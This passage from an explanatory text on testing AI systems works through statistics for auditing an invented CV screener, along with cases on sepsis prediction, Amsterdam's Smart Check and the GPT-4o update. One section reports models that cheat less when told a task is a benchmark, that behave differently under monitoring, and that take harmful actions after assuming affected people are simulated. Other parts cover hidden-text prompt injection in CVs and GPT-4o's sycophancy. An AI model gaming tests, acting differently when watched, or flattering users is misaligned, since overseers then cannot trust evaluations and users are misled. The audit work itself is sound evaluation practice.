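To measure agreement properly, two judges must score the same outputs without seeing each other's verdicts. Suppose that a recruiter and a language model each read 200 of the screener's summaries, chosen at random from the hidden-text tests, and mark those that give undeserved credit:

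| | Recruiter: undeserved credit | Recruiter: accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Model: undeserved credit | 6 | 8 |
| Model: accurate | 4 | 182 |

They agree on 188 of the 200, or 94%. But a program that called every summary accurate would agree with the recruiter on 190, or 95%, and would be useless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

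$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The recruiter marks 5% of the summaries and the model marks 7%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would mark a summary 0.05 × 0.07 = 0.35% of the time and both would pass it 0.95 × 0.93 = 88.35% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 88.7%, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.887}{1 - 0.887} \approx 0.47$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A program that calls everything accurate also scores 0. A kappa of 0.47 is a poor basis for letting the model judge alone.

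Kappa doesn't distinguish between missed failures and false alarms, so the report should include the table as well. Here the model missed 4 of the 10 bad summaries and wrongly flagged 8 of the 190 accurate ones. The recruiter can be wrong too, so two recruiters should score some of the summaries independently. If they often disagree, the definition of undeserved credit needs work before anyone concludes that the model is at fault.

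The error rates also show how far the model's counts could be off. Suppose that it reads another 5,000 summaries and flags 250. If $x$ of the 5,000 are really bad, the model should flag 60% of those and about 4.2% of the rest:

$$0.6x + 0.042(5{,}000 - x) = 250$$

This gives $x$ as about 71. The model's count of 250 would be more than three times too high, and the model would still have missed about 28 of the bad summaries. The estimate is rough because the 60% comes from only ten bad summaries. A recruiter should check everything the model flags and a random sample of what it passes.

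### Repeating, repairing and retesting

Testers also have to decide how many runs to do and how to count them. Under the plan for the screener, a hidden instruction counts as a success only if it works in at least two of three runs. This protects against flukes, but it can hide an attack that works only sometimes. The sentence that produced the false licence worked in 30% of runs, so it would meet the two-of-three rule only about 22% of the time. Yet an applicant who used it for three vacancies would have about a 66% chance ($1 - 0.7^3$) of getting a false qualification at least once. The testers should record how often each attack works and apply any pass mark afterwards.

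After the engineers make a repair, the testers rerun the attacks that worked. They should also keep some variants that the engineers have never seen, because a filter can block the known wordings but miss new ones. They need to rerun the honest CVs too, in case the repaired screener now rejects people it shouldn't. Park and colleagues interviewed four professional evaluators of AI systems, who wanted to be able to repeat a successful attack after a repair and wanted the auditing agents tested as well. If the company replaces its automated judge between rounds, it should score some of the old outputs again, or it may mistake a more lenient judge for a safer screener.

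Suppose the company repairs the screener and the testers try 300 new files, each with a different CV and a newly worded hidden instruction, and none of the instructions works. By the $3/n$ rule from the data audit, the true success rate could still be up to about 1%. If 1,000 of the 50,000 CVs that arrive each year contain hidden instructions, about ten could succeed.

Even this limit covers only attacks like the ones the testers tried, so no number of unsuccessful attacks can prove that the system will never fail. Applicants don't choose their wordings at random from the testers' files, and if a wording that works becomes popular online, far more than 1% of attacks could succeed.

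A low rate is less reassuring when somebody can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

At 1% per attempt, somebody who tries 100 times succeeds with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

The chance of success depends heavily on whether the attempts are independent. If 1% of wordings always work and the rest never do, an applicant who picks one wording and sends it to 100 vacancies has a 1% chance of success, because the result is the same every time. An applicant who picks a new wording each time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who can see which attempts come closest may do better still. The screener's applicants can't see their scores, but an agency that submits hundreds of CVs can see who gets interviews.

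To keep the chance of success over 100 independent attempts below 5%, the company would need a success rate of about 0.05% per attempt. Showing that would take about 5,800 trials with no successes. It might cost the company less to limit how many applications one person or agency can send.

Reporting how much effort an attack took is useful because a determined attacker may eventually succeed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its testers need to find a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, this time rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. Every system tested was still vulnerable, so pass-or-fail results would not have shown this improvement.

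### Paired tests and *Disparity Laundering*

Some failures can't be seen in any single output. If the screener gives an applicant 0.62, a recruiter can't tell whether the same CV would have scored 0.66 under another name. A paired test reveals the difference by changing only one detail and comparing the two scores.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, used paired tests on teams of language models that decided how urgently emergency patients needed care. They took 120 cases from real hospital records and wrote several versions of each, changing only the patient's race. "A 47-year-old male", for example, became "a 47-year-old Black male" or "a 47-year-old White male".

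Each team consisted of five copies of one model acting as doctors. The copies first answered separately, then revised their answers twice after reading some of the other copies' decisions. A final step combined the five answers into one. Wang and colleagues tested five models in four layouts, which determined whose decisions each copy could read, and ran each of the 20 combinations three times.

The teams rated urgency from 1, the most urgent, to 5. In all 20 combinations, the Black version of a case was rated more urgent on average than the White version. The same was true in 57 of the 60 separate runs, and the other three showed no gap. The average gaps were small, between about 0.02 and 0.07 of a level. For example, when all copies of the model Qwen3 could read one another's answers, 29 of 360 pairs ended with different ratings. The Black version was rated more urgent in 23 and the White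 version in 6.

One patient had a fever after a recent procedure. All five copies gave the White version of this patient level 3. For the Black version, three copies chose level 2 and two chose level 3, but those two switched to level 2 after reading the other copies' answers, which removed the only sign of disagreement. Someone who reviewed either version alone would have seen a unanimous and defensible decision.

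Reading the models' reasons didn't help either. In another set of runs, Wang and colleagues had two of the models explain their decisions. The two versions ended with different ratings in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those pairs mentioned race.

Repairs at the final step also failed. Telling that step to ignore race, or removing race from the text it read, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 of a level, because the copies' earlier ratings already reflected race. Asking every copy to guard against its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

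Wang and colleagues' preferred remedy was to give each copy a different version of the patient. When all five copies could read one another's answers, this reduced the gap between those that saw the Black and White versions by 67% to 94%. Removing race from everything the team reads is simpler. It eliminates the gap by design, and it barely changed accuracy in the study. It would be less effective for CVs, because a school or club can also suggest an applicant's ethnicity.

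Wang and colleagues conclude that auditing each model separately can't show that a team is safe. For race, however, the individual copies already favoured the Black version before they read any other answers, so a paired test of one model would have revealed the direction of the gap. The evidence for a bias that appears only in teams is more limited. It comes from ten cases with one model, in which a difference between men and women appeared during the discussion but not in the final decisions.

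### Whether the runs are independent and the differences are errors

All 20 combinations favoured the Black version, but they used the same 120 cases, so a few unusual cases could have influenced every result. The results therefore can't be treated as independent coin tosses, for which the chance of all 20 favouring the Black version would be about one in a million. Wang and colleagues describe their figures without testing whether chance could explain them.

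In the Qwen3 example, if all 29 differences were independent, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 23 to 6 only about 0.23% of the time. But each case ran three times. If the same cases differed in every run, there were only about ten independent differences, split 8 to 2, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time.

The results for another model, Llama, are more convincing. Its teams rated the two versions differently in 70 of 1,440 pairs across the four layouts, and they rated the Black version more urgent every time. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier studies of single models that found a gap in the same direction. The direction is therefore probably real for models like these, but the size of the gap and the differences between layouts are much less certain.

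Some of the differences are also noise, because the models' answers were partly random. In one case, a team rated the same White version 4, 3 and 4 in three runs. Wang and colleagues don't report how often ratings changed when the case stayed the same. If random changes are equally likely in both directions, about 12 of Qwen3's 29 differences could be noise.

Even a real difference doesn't show which answer is wrong. For 60 of the cases, the researchers had the hospital's record of urgency. In four of the five models, the answers for the Black version were slightly closer to that record, because the models tended to underestimate urgency and the word "Black" moved their answers towards more urgent care. That record is a human judgement and could also be biased.

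Wang and colleagues argue that the gap is harmful in either direction, because emergency care is limited and should depend on need. Comparing accuracy between groups would not have revealed the gap, because the average error for the Black and White versions differed by at most 0.034 of a level for any model.

The name test for the CV screener needs the same care. It has 8,000 runs but only 200 CVs, so the auditor should first calculate the gap between two groups of names within each CV and then average the 200 gaps. If the average is 0.025 and the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95% confidence interval is

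$$0.025 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.10}{\sqrt{200}}$$

or about 0.011 to 0.039. The gap is unlikely to be luck, and it exceeds the plan's limit of 0.02, so the screener fails.

The auditor should also check whether both names in each combination of sex and ethnicity show the effect, because a single unusual name could cause it. Some details may legitimately matter, such as an applicant's native language for a job that requires it. The plan should specify in advance which changes should make no difference.

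### Models that suspect a test

All these tests rely on a system behaving the same way in use as in testing. For the most capable models, this assumption is becoming less safe. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests of models before release and finds that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the study also found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them.

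A paired test, which runs the same task with and without a cue that it is an evaluation, can measure how much the cue changes a model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which its author calls tentative, in which Anthropic's models were given a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

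Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and a correct description moved the results in the opposite direction from a false one. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may therefore fail a test even though it would handle a similar situation correctly in real use.

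Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models went from showing almost no suspicion of being tested to showing nearly as much as US models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made in 43% of transcripts. He complains that the company hardly estimates how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount the results.

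The CV screener reads one document at a time and has much less scope to adapt to testing than an agent with a long task, but it is still easy to check. The testers can run the 200 CVs from the name test in three versions: unchanged, with a line that mentions a test, and with a line that mentions a test for bias. If the gap between names shrinks only in the third version, the screener treats applicants more equally when the CV mentions bias testing, and real applicants won't get that benefit. The testers should also remove obvious clues from the ordinary test files, such as file names containing "test".

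*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of a failure, even if the model had guessed that the situation was artificial. The paper studies a security incident in AISI's own tests. Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people its actions would affect were simulated. In replications of the incident, it frequently took harmful actions even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that they would hurt real people.

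## Trying the system on real cases before launch

Adversarial tests can't show how a system will handle the cases that actually arrive. Files may come in a new format, applicants may differ from past ones, and staff may use the output in ways nobody planned. A developer can look for these problems before launch in three ways, which put different people at risk:

| Method | What it can reveal | Who could be harmed | What should stop it |
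|---|---|---|---|
| Validation at a new site: running the system on another organisation's records | Whether its accuracy depends on the people, habits or equipment of one place | Nobody through its decisions, though more staff handle private records | Accuracy below a limit set in advance |
| Silent run: running it on live cases without letting the output affect anyone | Changed or missing data, and error rates on current cases | Nobody through its decisions, with the same privacy risk | Accuracy below the limit, or far more flagged cases than expected |
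| Limited pilot: letting it affect a small number of real decisions | How staff respond to the output, and whether decisions improve | Everyone whose case is in the pilot | Any severe harm, at once, or a gap between groups above a set limit |

### What a silent run can reveal

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent run at a Toronto children's hospital. The model read ultrasound images of children's swollen kidneys and predicted which had an obstruction that would need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, its AUC was 0.90. From August to December 2020, researchers ran it on images from new clinic visits and hid the predictions from the doctors, who treated their patients as usual. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. Its sensitivity was 100%, but only because it flagged all 523 kidneys, including the 387 with no obstruction.

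The team suspected three causes: the new patients were younger, more of the obstructions were on the right side, and the images looked different. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. But the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs before running the model, the AUC rose to about 0.85. Testing on the original data could not have revealed this fault, because the training and test images had the same format.

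Kwong and colleagues then retrained the model on both sets of images and tried it on another 711 kidneys in a second silent run. They needed new cases because they had used the first run to find and repair the fault. The AUC was 0.91 and sensitivity was 97%, but the model still wrongly flagged 46% of the kidneys without an obstruction. It found all six obstructions in girls, but with so few cases, a model with a true sensitivity of 61% would do the same about 5% of the time ($0.61^6 \approx 0.05$).

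The invented CV screener could score about 4,000 CVs over a month while recruiters read every CV without seeing the scores. In the first test, it flagged 11.6% of applicants. If it flags 25% during this trial, the company will know within days that something has changed, before the recruiters have decided who is suitable.

Suppose the engineers have also tried to fix how the screener handles career breaks. About 1% of applicants are suitable people who have taken one, so about 40 should apply during the month. The company could decide in advance not to start a pilot if the screener misses 15 or more of them. If the fix worked and the screener misses 20%, the chance of 15 or more misses is under 1%. If it still misses half, the chance is 96%. The company can end the run at the fifteenth miss. Checking the count after every case doesn't make a false alarm more likely, because the number of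 misses never goes down.

Another advantage of a silent run is that real cases contain few clues that the system is being tested. But the results are only as reliable as the outcomes used for comparison. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical scores such as AUC, but far fewer checked the system's output against what doctors in the clinic found. The review also found no formal guidelines for such trials.

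A silent run also can't show what people will do with the output. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart drugs, leaves that to later studies in which doctors see the predictions. Those studies can measure how often doctors override the model and whether they trust it too much. Similarly, only a pilot would show whether recruiters using the screener stop reading the CVs.

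### Epic's sepsis model at a new site

Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to US hospitals, released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages organs. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

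The model's AUC was 0.63. At the threshold the researchers examined, it raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709 (67%), and about 12% of its alerts were right. Only 183 of the 843 patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time. A hospital would have had to respond to alerts in about 38 stays to find one patient whose treatment the model could have improved.

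Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between claimed and measured accuracy to Epic's labels. Epic had identified sepsis partly from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, including cases they had already recognised.

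Epic replied that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It would, but it would also miss more than 67% of sepsis cases and could not improve the AUC.

A later Michigan study measured how much the model relied on doctors' own suspicions. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time using predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% using only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% using only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. A test on past records can easily miss this kind of leakage, because the records already include the doctor's order.

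In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tracked its performance over 227,091 visits at four health systems. Its AUC was much better, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the old version at every site. But to catch 60% of cases, one site needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. A hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss many more patients than it expected or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. Even at the right threshold, only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct.

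Michigan's 60% figure also leaves out 30% of the sepsis cases there. The model can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. If the model gives those patients no useful warning, it catches 60% of the other 70%, or 42% of all cases.

Wong and colleagues collected their data after the hospitals had started using the new version. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. A system is hard to switch off for a fair test once staff rely on it. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, more than 100 organisations still used the original version.

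### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

A model can also fail in the setting it was built for. Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. They find nothing wrong in more than half of cases, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of them and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

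*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of public systems in real use are rare. Smart Check is an exception because Amsterdam gave the system's code and documents to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The newsroom's *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* is the fullest account of the model.

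Smart Check used 15 features, such as previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which learns how each feature affects the score and adds up the effects, so staff can see why an application scored highly. Applications with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator.

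An explainable model can still learn from bad labels. The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations and admitted that the label "investigation worthy" was open to interpretation. More than 50% of the training cases had that label, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

The city also consulted its Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients and advocates. Their objections led the city to drop age and other variables. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

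### What the original model's figures describe

Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Only the false discovery rate was worse for Dutch applicants.

Lighthouse Reports had data from the training and test set, from a trial on past applications and from the live pilot, but doesn't say which of these the figures come from. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of people who did not deserve investigation, which is 40% of non-Dutch applicants (17.68 / 43.88) and 53% of Dutch ones (13.70 / 25.86). The other 60% and 47% did deserve it. Those rates resemble the training data and are far above the 7% whom caseworkers flagged.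 However, the false positive share is 29% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones, close to the 30% gap the city found in its trial on past applications. The source is therefore uncertain, but the table should not be read as a forecast that Smart Check would send half of Amsterdam's non-Dutch applicants to an investigator.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share so that each group would bear the same burden of wrongful investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on efficiency. The choice is defensible, but it doesn't give innocent people in each group the same chance of being wrongly flagged. If the share were 15% for both groups in the table, the model would wrongly flag 37% of innocent non-Dutch applicants (15 / 40.3) and 28% of innocent Dutch applicants (15 / 53.0).

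### The reweighting and the pilot

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged applications with no consequences for the applicants, so the test worked much like a silent run on past cases. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few developers do. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch nationals.

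The city reweighted the training data to correct the bias by nationality. Suppose, as an invented example, that a dataset has 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators labelled 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western applicants worth investigating. Each labelled Western applicant gets a weight of 50/40, or 1.25, and each labelled non-Western applicant gets 50/60, or about 0.83. For applicants without the label, the weights are swapped, so the 60 Western applicants get 0.83 each and the 40 non-Western applicants get 1.25. Each group then counts as 50 labelled and 50 unlabelled applicants, and nationality no longer predicts the label in training.

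After the reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. The city announced in the national register of algorithms that the model treated nearly all groups more equally than city staff did. But it had not checked whether the reweighting made things worse for full-time parents. The model had already wrongly flagged them more often than other people, and they did worse after the change.

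Sources give different dates for the pilot. *Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, gives April to July 2023. A project overview from the city gives April to August, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The pilot ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model.

The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose, and they were about as likely to find a problem as under the old process. According to the city's more favourable overview, the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

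It may be fair to call the gap between men and women "inconclusive", depending on the error rates. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, $z$ is about 1.4, and chance could easily explain the gap. If it wrongly flagged 20% and 24.4%, $z$ is about 2.1, and the gap is statistically significant.

The claim that the model did better than the old method is harder to accept, because the pilot may have had nothing to compare it with. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, but the Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications. The register describes staff checking the applications the model flagged, which would not show what caseworkers would have done with the rest. The city could have avoided this problem by sending a random half of the applications through the old process.

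### What a higher threshold could have fixed

The rise in investigations was probably the easiest fault to repair. In the table, the original model flagged 44% of the Dutch applicants who deserved investigation and 26% of those who didn't. If 470 of 1,000 applicants deserve investigation, about 60% of the model's flags are right. If only 70 do, it flags 31 of them and 240 others, so 11% of its 271 flags are right. A threshold that suits the training data is therefore much too low for ordinary applications. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations and probably made each one more likely to find an error, though the model would have missed more errors.

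No threshold could have corrected the subjective labels or changed how the model ranked people. If the model gave innocent women higher scores than innocent men, many of those women would still have been above a higher threshold. The gap between women and men might have grown or shrunk, and the city would have had to test again to find out. Separate thresholds for each nationality could have equalised the false positive share, but the city would have been treating people differently because of their nationality.

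Lighthouse Reports concludes that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". That goes further than the impossibility proofs, which concern only exact equality. Suppose a more accurate model catches 80% of both groups in the table who deserve investigation, and wrongly flags 15% of innocent non-Dutch applicants and 10% of innocent Dutch ones. Every gap shrinks:

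| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | Original model | More accurate model (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 10.9 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 5.0 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 1.1 |

Smart Check involved a trade-off because reweighting changed who bore the errors without making the model much more accurate. The gap in the false discovery rate grew as the gap in false positives closed. The reweighting also led to a worse result for parents, which was not mathematically necessary.

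### How journalists audited records they could not see

European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving journalists the records of individual applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead wrote the tests and sent the code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and returned only totals.

The city supplied confusion matrices for eight ways of dividing applicants, including by gender, citizenship and parenthood. It did this for all three datasets and for the model before and after reweighting, which makes 48 comparisons. The disputed fairness measures are all ratios of counts in these matrices, so the journalists could calculate measures that the city had not chosen and found the worse results for parents this way.

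The comparisons divided applicants by one characteristic at a time, so they could not show how the model treated groups defined by a combination of characteristics, such as migrant women. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting might leave biases affecting such groups.

The journalists also had to trust that the city had not invented the numbers. They saw no sign that it had, and the results largely agreed with the city's internal reports. A more practical problem was that the city could not reproduce how it had split its data into training and test sets. Its figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain.

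An auditor could reduce these problems by recording a digital fingerprint of each data file at the start and adding some invented records whose correct results only the auditor knows. The organisation should also withhold very small counts, which could identify somebody. With those precautions, an outside auditor could test the CV screener on real applications without the client sending any CVs.

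### Whether the pilot was a success

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. It had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. One view is that the audit worked because the city looked for bias, found it and stopped before the system reached every applicant. Some of the team wanted another 12 months to improve the model.

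This view leaves out the people whom the pilot wrongly sent to investigators. Neither Lighthouse Reports nor Pulitzer Center mentions a trial of the reweighted model on fresh applications before the pilot. Kwong and colleagues tested their repaired kidney model in a second silent run. In Amsterdam, a second run could have revealed the reversed bias without putting anyone under investigation.

The condition for continuing was also unworkable. According to the city's overview, the project ended because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination "with certainty", which no pilot could have done. A numerical limit would have been more useful, such as continuing only if the city could rule out a gap of more than five percentage points in false positive share. With 800 men at 10% and 800 women at 12.2%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.9 to 5.3 points. Because that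 interval extends just past five points, the city would have known that it needed somewhat more data, which it could have collected silently.

De Zwart draws a different lesson. He told the reporters that the city had used every tool of responsible AI and had still gone ahead with "fundamentally a bad idea". In his view, nobody can predict an individual's behaviour from other people's past. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, policing and migration. It argues that "risk of fraud" can't be measured reliably, that data on past enforcement reflect past injustice, and that technical fixes solve neither problem.

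Smart Check supports the argument about labels, since every test of the model relied on investigators' judgements of who deserved investigation. It is weaker evidence that every such system must discriminate, because it was a single model with a badly chosen threshold and a short pilot. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who studied fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that careful work could make some systems acceptable, but that the money might be better spent on preventing fraud.

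Stopping the model did not make the process fair either, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

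## Deciding on launch and acting on the findings

A workable launch decision needs limits that a test can show the system has met or missed, which Amsterdam's demand for certainty about Smart Check did not provide. Some industries have such limits. Raji and colleagues cite a maximum failure probability of one in a billion per hour of use for critical aircraft systems. Auditors of hiring software have no comparable figure beyond the four-fifths rule, so a company has to choose its own limits before testing.

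Raji and colleagues want companies to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so a company may have more to do even after its system meets a limit. If the invented CV screener's scores differed by 0.015 between names, the difference would be within the limit of 0.02, but the company should still remove names before scoring because that costs almost nothing.

### From test results to fixes

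The table below continues the screener's failure list. It includes results from the earlier tests and new ones, all invented. Severity and likelihood run from 1 to 10, and likelihood is the team's estimate after the fix.

| Failure | Limit | First result | Fix and owner | Retest | Severity, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names change the score | Gap of 0.02 | 0.025 | Remove names before scoring (engineering lead) | 0 | 9, 2 |
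| Personal data reach the wrong people | No leaks | None in 5,000 requests | Keep other applicants' CVs out of the model's input (privacy officer) | None in 5,000 | 9, 1 |
| Suitable people with career breaks rejected | Sensitivity gap of 10 points | 75 points | Retrain with more such applicants (engineering lead) | 5 points | 8, 3 |
| Past recruiters' mistakes copied | 5% of labels wrong | 8.5% | Have independent recruiters relabel the data (head of data) | 3% | 8, 4 |
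| Recruiters don't read the CVs | 8 of 10 planted errors caught | Not tested | Train recruiters (client's head of recruitment) | Not tested | 7, 6 |
| Finance scores unreliable | Impact ratio of 0.8, unless chance could explain the gap | 0.70, $z$ = 6.8 | Collect more applications (client) | Not ready | 6, 9 |
| Files misread | 1% of files | 4% | Send unreadable files to a recruiter (engineering lead) | 0.5% | 6, 2 |
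| Summaries invent qualifications | None | 6 of 20 runs | Switch summaries off (product manager) | Cannot happen | 5, 1 |
| Hidden text raises the score | No successes | Several | Strip hidden text (security lead) | 0 of 300 | 4, 3 |

Most of these fixes lower the likelihood of a failure but not its severity. Removing names doesn't bring the likelihood down to 1, because other clues to ethnicity remain.

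The company ran every retest on the version it plans to launch. The first results came from several versions and two different thresholds, so nobody could combine them to judge the final product. Repairs can also cause new failures, as when Amsterdam's reweighting made its model worse for parents.

The career-break result is less certain than it looks in the table. Suppose the company ran the repaired screener silently on 4,000 warehouse CVs, about six weeks of applications, and it missed 4 of 40 suitable people with career breaks (10%) and 8 of 160 others (5%). The gap is 5 points, but the 95% confidence interval is about −5 to 15 points, so the true gap could still be over the limit. To bring the top of the interval down to 10 points, the company would need about 160 suitable applicants with career breaks, which would take more than five months.

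The company should therefore decide in advance whether only the estimate or the whole interval has to be within the limit. It might accept the estimate for a small pilot and require the whole interval for a full launch.

### Launch, restricted launch or cancellation

Suppose the company wrote down this rule before testing:

- **Launch** if the final version is within every limit and testers have checked every failure on the list.
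- **Restricted launch** if the company can prevent the remaining failures, or keep their harm small, by limiting the jobs, features or number of applicants.
- **Cancellation** if a failure with a severity of 8 or more is still over its limit after two rounds of repairs and no restriction would help, or if the purpose turns out to be wrong.

The screener can't launch fully, because finance is over its limit and nobody knows whether recruiters will read the CVs. It qualifies for a three-month launch restricted to warehouse jobs, without summaries. During that time the company would plant ten obvious errors, such as an applicant without a required licence, among the CVs the screener recommends, and count how many the recruiters catch.

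If the gap for career breaks had stayed at 40 points, the company might still have avoided cancellation by sending every CV with a career break straight to a recruiter. But many CVs give only years, so a program would miss some shorter breaks. The company would have to test that restriction too.

The company should state the residual risk as a number of people. About 35,000 warehouse CVs arrive each year, and 5% of the applicants are suitable, of whom 350 have career breaks and 1,400 do not. At the retested rates, the screener would wrongly reject 35 suitable applicants with career breaks and 70 without, or 105 people a year, compared with 350 before the repair. Hidden text adds a smaller risk. If 700 CVs contain hidden instructions, up to about seven could succeed.

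Recruiters could read a random 5% of the rejected CVs. That would recover only about five of the 105 people, but it would let the company notice if the number of misses tripled.

### Who may refuse the launch

Someone needs the authority to stop a launch. Under SMACTR, the auditors present their findings to the company's leaders and the product team, and the repair plan informs the decision to deploy. The auditors can advise against a launch, but the procedure doesn't give them a veto.

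*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) defines accountability as a relationship in which a forum can demand information, discuss it and impose a sanction. Kun argues that there is no accountability without a sanction. Before a launch, the obvious sanction is to refuse to allow the launch.

For the screener, the company could give this power to a head of audit who reports to the board and whose pay doesn't depend on sales. The chief executive might be able to overrule a refusal, but only by signing a written reason that goes into the audit report. The client should have its own right to refuse, because the screener's errors affect its applicants.

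### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can have good test results, testers who have doubts about the model, and no rule for deciding which should prevail. OpenAI was in this position in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

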